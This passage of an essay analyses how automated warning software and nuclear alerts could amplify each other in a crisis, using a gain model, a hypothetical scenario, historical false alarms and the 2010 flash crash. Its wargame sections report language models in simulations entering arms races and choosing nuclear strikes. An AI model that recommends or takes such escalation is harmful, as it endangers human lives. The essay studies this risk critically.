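|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | No limit: every round adds another 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | No limit: every round adds more than the last |

Several weak loops can have the same effect. If each of five loops has a gain of 0.2 and also passes 0.2 to each of the other four, their combined gain is 1.

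The 0.6 is how strongly a process feeds itself, and c is how strongly it affects the other. Nobody has measured either number for a nuclear system. Like the simpler formula for a single loop, the model assumes that both numbers stay the same from round to round.

If alerts pass a share c₁ of the disturbance to alarms and alarms pass back a share c₂, the disturbance grows without limit only when c₁ × c₂ is greater than 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If either share is zero, the disturbance always fades. A rule against changing alarm thresholds during an alert would set c₁ to zero and so prevent runaway growth in this model, even if every alarm still raised the alert level.

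Software that speeds up warning and planning could make a crisis more dangerous even without raising the combined gain, because leaders would have less time to notice a disturbance growing. At a combined gain of 1.1, a disturbance takes about seven rounds to double. That is a week if each round takes a day, but only a little over half an hour if each takes five minutes.

### One night in a hypothetical crisis

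Suppose that countries A and B both have nuclear weapons and plans to launch on warning, and that their navies have been fighting for two days.

At 02:00, one of A's satellites stops sending data for 90 seconds. The satellite serves both nuclear warning and the naval war, which makes it what the Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls "entangled". A's software compares the silence with recent jamming and reports "probable interference, 70 percent". This is the loop of compounding false alarms, because an ordinary fault looks hostile only because of the fighting. During the Cold War, NORAD officers worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. If anyone asked the satellite's engineers, they could stop the process here by explaining that the same fault occurred last month.

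At 02:05, the duty officer passes the report on without calling the engineers, because the software has been right for years. She is now relying on automated advice, which she could avoid by checking the raw data first.

At 02:20, A's commanders fear that B is blinding them before a strike on A's mobile missiles, so they ask permission to move the launchers out of their garages. The loop at work here is fear of a disarming strike. A's president could refuse or tell B about the move beforehand. He has time for either because no sensor has reported a missile.

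At 02:50, B's satellites photograph the launchers on the road. B doesn't know about the silent satellite, so it doesn't know why A is moving them. B's software, trained on simulated surprise attacks, labels the movement "launch preparation". B now has a false alarm of its own. Its analysts could stop it by checking whether A's submarines and bombers are also preparing, as they probably would be before a real attack.

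At 03:10, A sends a message over the hotline that the move is defensive. B's leaders doubt it because A never explained last spring's intrusion into B's military network. Their doubt, part of the loop of eroding trust, leads them to put their own missiles on alert. They could still wait an hour and watch.

At 03:25, A's software detects B's alert and raises its estimate of hostile interference from 70 to 90 percent. B went on alert in response to A's own precaution, but the software counts the alert as evidence of an attack. To stop the process here, someone has to ask whether B is only responding to A.

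How strongly B's alert points to an attack depends on how likely B was to go on alert anyway. Suppose A's leaders put the chance that B is planning an attack at 1 percent. B would go on alert 95 percent of the time if it were planning one, and 90 percent of the time if it were only responding to A's launchers. The alert is then almost no evidence of a planned attack, and the chance stays at about 1 percent. But if the software uses the rate for an ordinary night, when a peaceful B would go on alert only 1 percent of the time, it calculates a 49 percent chance of attack.

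A person approves every step in this scenario, and most of these people have reasonable grounds for doing so. Nobody breaks a rule or hands a decision to a machine. Most ways to stop the process involve waiting or looking for information that isn't on the screen, and both mean accepting some risk that the attack is real.

### How slow loops prepare fast ones

The night's events take less than an hour and a half, but many of their causes are years old. Rivalry between the two countries' AI programmes plays no direct part that night, but it may much earlier have led B to field its image software before testing it on movements that were not attacks. Over years of correct reports, the duty officer lost the habit of checking them, and distrust built up through old incidents and cancelled visits.

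These slow loops help set the numbers in the model. Less testing and less practice strengthen the link between a false alarm and an alert, while distrust strengthens B's reaction to A. Suppose these changes raise c by 0.02 a year from 0.3. After four years the combined gain is 0.98, and a small disturbance grows fiftyfold before it levels off, but after five years the gain reaches 1 and the disturbance keeps growing.

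For most of that time, every scare still ends peacefully, but scares last longer. A disturbance takes between one and two rounds to shrink by half at a gain of 0.6, almost seven at 0.9 and 34 at 0.98. Governments could look for this in their own records by measuring how long forces take to return to normal after each false alarm or incident at sea. Few incidents are alike, so the trend would be hard to read, but it would be better evidence than the absence of a disaster.

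Governments can spend years improving testing, training and diplomacy before a crisis, but they have almost no chance to do so during one. At that point, they can only wait, ask questions or hold back some of their forces.

### Interacting alerts

People worried about nuclear alerts reinforcing each other long before modern AI. In the late Cold War essay *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken argued that warning systems had joined the American and Soviet arsenals into "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side could detect the other's precautions almost immediately and felt it had to respond. Bracken compared this with 1914, when mobilisation orders worked like ratchets, moving Europe toward war with no way to reverse.

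Bracken's central idea is tight coupling, where a small disturbance in one part of a system quickly affects the rest. In peacetime, the checks in nuclear warning systems are strong, and he notes that NORAD and other commands safely handled some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. Going on alert removes some of those checks so that forces can act faster. A system that is very safe in peacetime could therefore be much less safe in a crisis.

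Bracken uses the night of 5 November 1956 to show how unrelated events can look like an attack. Britain and France were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal, Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian uprising, and Moscow had just sent London and Paris a strong warning. Within hours, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that all this might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

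The jets reported over Turkey were swans. The fighters were a much smaller group than reported and were escorting Syria's president home from Moscow, the bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. People took the timing as evidence that the events were connected. Software that searches thousands of sources for patterns will find more such coincidences, although it might also find innocent explanations, such as the exercise schedule.

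Interacting alerts can also die down. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. The Soviet Union apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. In the model's terms, the gain was well below 1. But this happened in peacetime, when, as Bracken points out, each side could see that most of the other's forces were inactive. That reassurance might be missing in a crisis.

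Two other scholars examined what alerts do inside a country. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that both sides moved toward launch on warning because they feared for their vulnerable command systems. Scott Sagan showed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that precautions can themselves cause accidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

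A false alarm that ends safely may show that the safeguards work or that the world has been lucky, so it is hard to say whether such stories should be reassuring. A Hudson Institute paper cites Sagan's phrase for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls". Both sides have been on full alert at the same time too rarely to settle the question.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets provide a better-documented case of automated systems amplifying each other's actions. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. American market regulators published a joint report on the crash that September.

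According to the regulators, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. As futures got cheaper, other traders sold shares, which spread the fall to the share market. Each program followed its instructions, and none was designed with the others in mind.

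The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and buyers returned. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent a share. Regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a single stock after its price moves suddenly.

The comparison with nuclear forces is limited, because the trading programs acted without human approval and the participants mainly risked money, but it still shows what a nuclear crisis lacks. An exchange can stop every trader at once, so nobody loses by pausing. No authority can do that to two nuclear states, and a state that pauses alone may fear that the other will use the time to prepare an attack. A hotline lets leaders ask for a pause but can't impose one. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel trades. Low prices also help end a crash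 by attracting buyers who expect to profit, but high tension gives nobody a similar reason to step in.

### Wargames with machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate. The study was exploratory and did not include nuclear forces. It makes the fast loops more plausible but doesn't show how strong they are.

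In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran wargames with no human players. Eight copies of one language model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others without any conflict. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

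Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues also warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the models' behaviour. Since the same model controlled all eight countries in a game, the arms races may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a game closer to a two-sided nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, against each other or copies of themselves. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

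Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves and threats, and no player chose any of the eight options for withdrawal or concession. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

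The rules and prompts explain at least part of this. The player who escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Several prompts described backing down as a disaster. In one, players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A player that strikes after reading such instructions may be following them more than showing a general tendency toward nuclear war.

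The game also included random accidents, which could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps but never lower it. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counted 46 accidents. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two of them because accidents escalated less extreme actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Accidents that only escalate are a reasonable way to test how players react to a mistake, but they make the final results a poor measure of the models' own choices.

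The figure of 20 games may also be too high. Payne's scale ranks threats against cities above using a tactical weapon, so his count of games that reached tactical use or higher may include some in which a player only made threats. According to the LessWrong critic's reading of Payne's data, even the most aggressive model chose options at or above tactical use in at most 11 percent of its actions.

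Payne's comparisons between games are more useful for understanding feedback loops than his totals. In a scenario testing alliance leadership, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. A 40-turn game of the same scenario between two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond statements that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The strength of a loop may therefore depend as much on who is reacting as on the situation.

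GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. This fits the worry that short decision times make leaders more aggressive. But the scenarios about a first strike and regime survival were among those with deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found models much less likely to choose nuclear weapons. It gave eight models 76 written crisis scenarios, with different countries in the decision-maker's role, and asked them to choose one of five answers. Two of the answers involved nuclear weapons, one as a threat and one as actual use, so random guessing would have produced a nuclear answer 40 percent of the time. The models chose a nuclear answer 8 to 23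 percent of the time, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 percent of the time.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. An officer who asked once and got a calm recommendation might have been advised to threaten force the next time.

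Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different results. Jensen and colleagues' questions end after one answer, so an opponent can't respond. Payne's games allow loops to develop, but also let the rewards for escalation add up over many turns. To separate these causes, researchers could repeat his games with accidents that can reduce escalation as well as increase it, and with no territory awarded for escalating. Newer versions have replaced all three of Payne's models and most of those in the benchmark, so the exact rates are already out of date.

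Realism is a further problem. AI Frontiers objects that AI does not have the role these studies give it, and that no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war. People are also more restrained than the models in some games, such as Schneider and colleagues' wargames, where few teams used nuclear weapons. The language-model games are most relevant to a less dramatic use, in which staff ask a model to assess a rival or draft options. They suggest that the model's advice could vary with the wording, the deadline and chance.

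### Looking for links that no single office sees

A nuclear fail-safe review broadly examines a country's nuclear weapons systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. In 2022, Congress required a new independent review of the American system. That review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paper *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Isabelle Williams of NTI wants all nuclear states to conduct new reviews that cover AI. She argues that older reviews may have assumed that systems behave as designed and can be tested adequately, and that these assumptions may not hold for AI.

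Such reviews suit the problem of connected loops because otherwise nobody is responsible for examining the whole. In the hypothetical crisis, one office runs the satellite, another buys the software, a third trains the duty officer and a fourth moves the launchers. Each could pass its own inspection. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that even the fullest descriptions leave out many ordinary networks connected to them. A hundred systems form 4,950 possible pairs, and although most pairs will have no connection, somebody has to find those that do.

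Reviewers could trace a single false report from the sensor to the president's briefing, recording every program and person that uses it. They could then repeat the exercise with a second, simultaneous fault and with forces on alert, since that is when checks disappear. They could also ask who would learn that an alarm threshold had changed, and whether the software accounts for the country's own military moves when it judges a rival's alert.

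War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a stricter standard, borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power, that would set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch. Reviewers would have to judge the safety of the whole system instead of checking only that a human is in the loop. But nobody can measure such a small probability directly. If five safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, an error would get through once in 100,000 cases. A shared fault that disables all five once in 1,000 cases would make the true risk about a hundred times higher. The accuracy of the estimate would therefore depend on how well reviewers search for shared faults, though having to calculate it might make them search harder.

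A review also goes out of date quickly. The American one took about two years, which is long enough for a military to replace much of its software. A permanent team that examined every major update would help more than a large study once a decade, but it would need the authority to delay an update that commanders wanted.

NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* emphasises that a review requires no negotiation, so governments can start without waiting for their rivals. But a review that one government conducts alone can cover only one side of an interacting alert. Reviewers in country A could find every weak point up to the moment the launchers leave their garages, but they could not test how B's software would interpret the photographs. NTI has held workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, a list that does not include Russia.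 Rivals could tell each other which of their routine military movements their own reviewers had found easiest to mistake for an attack, without sharing any code.
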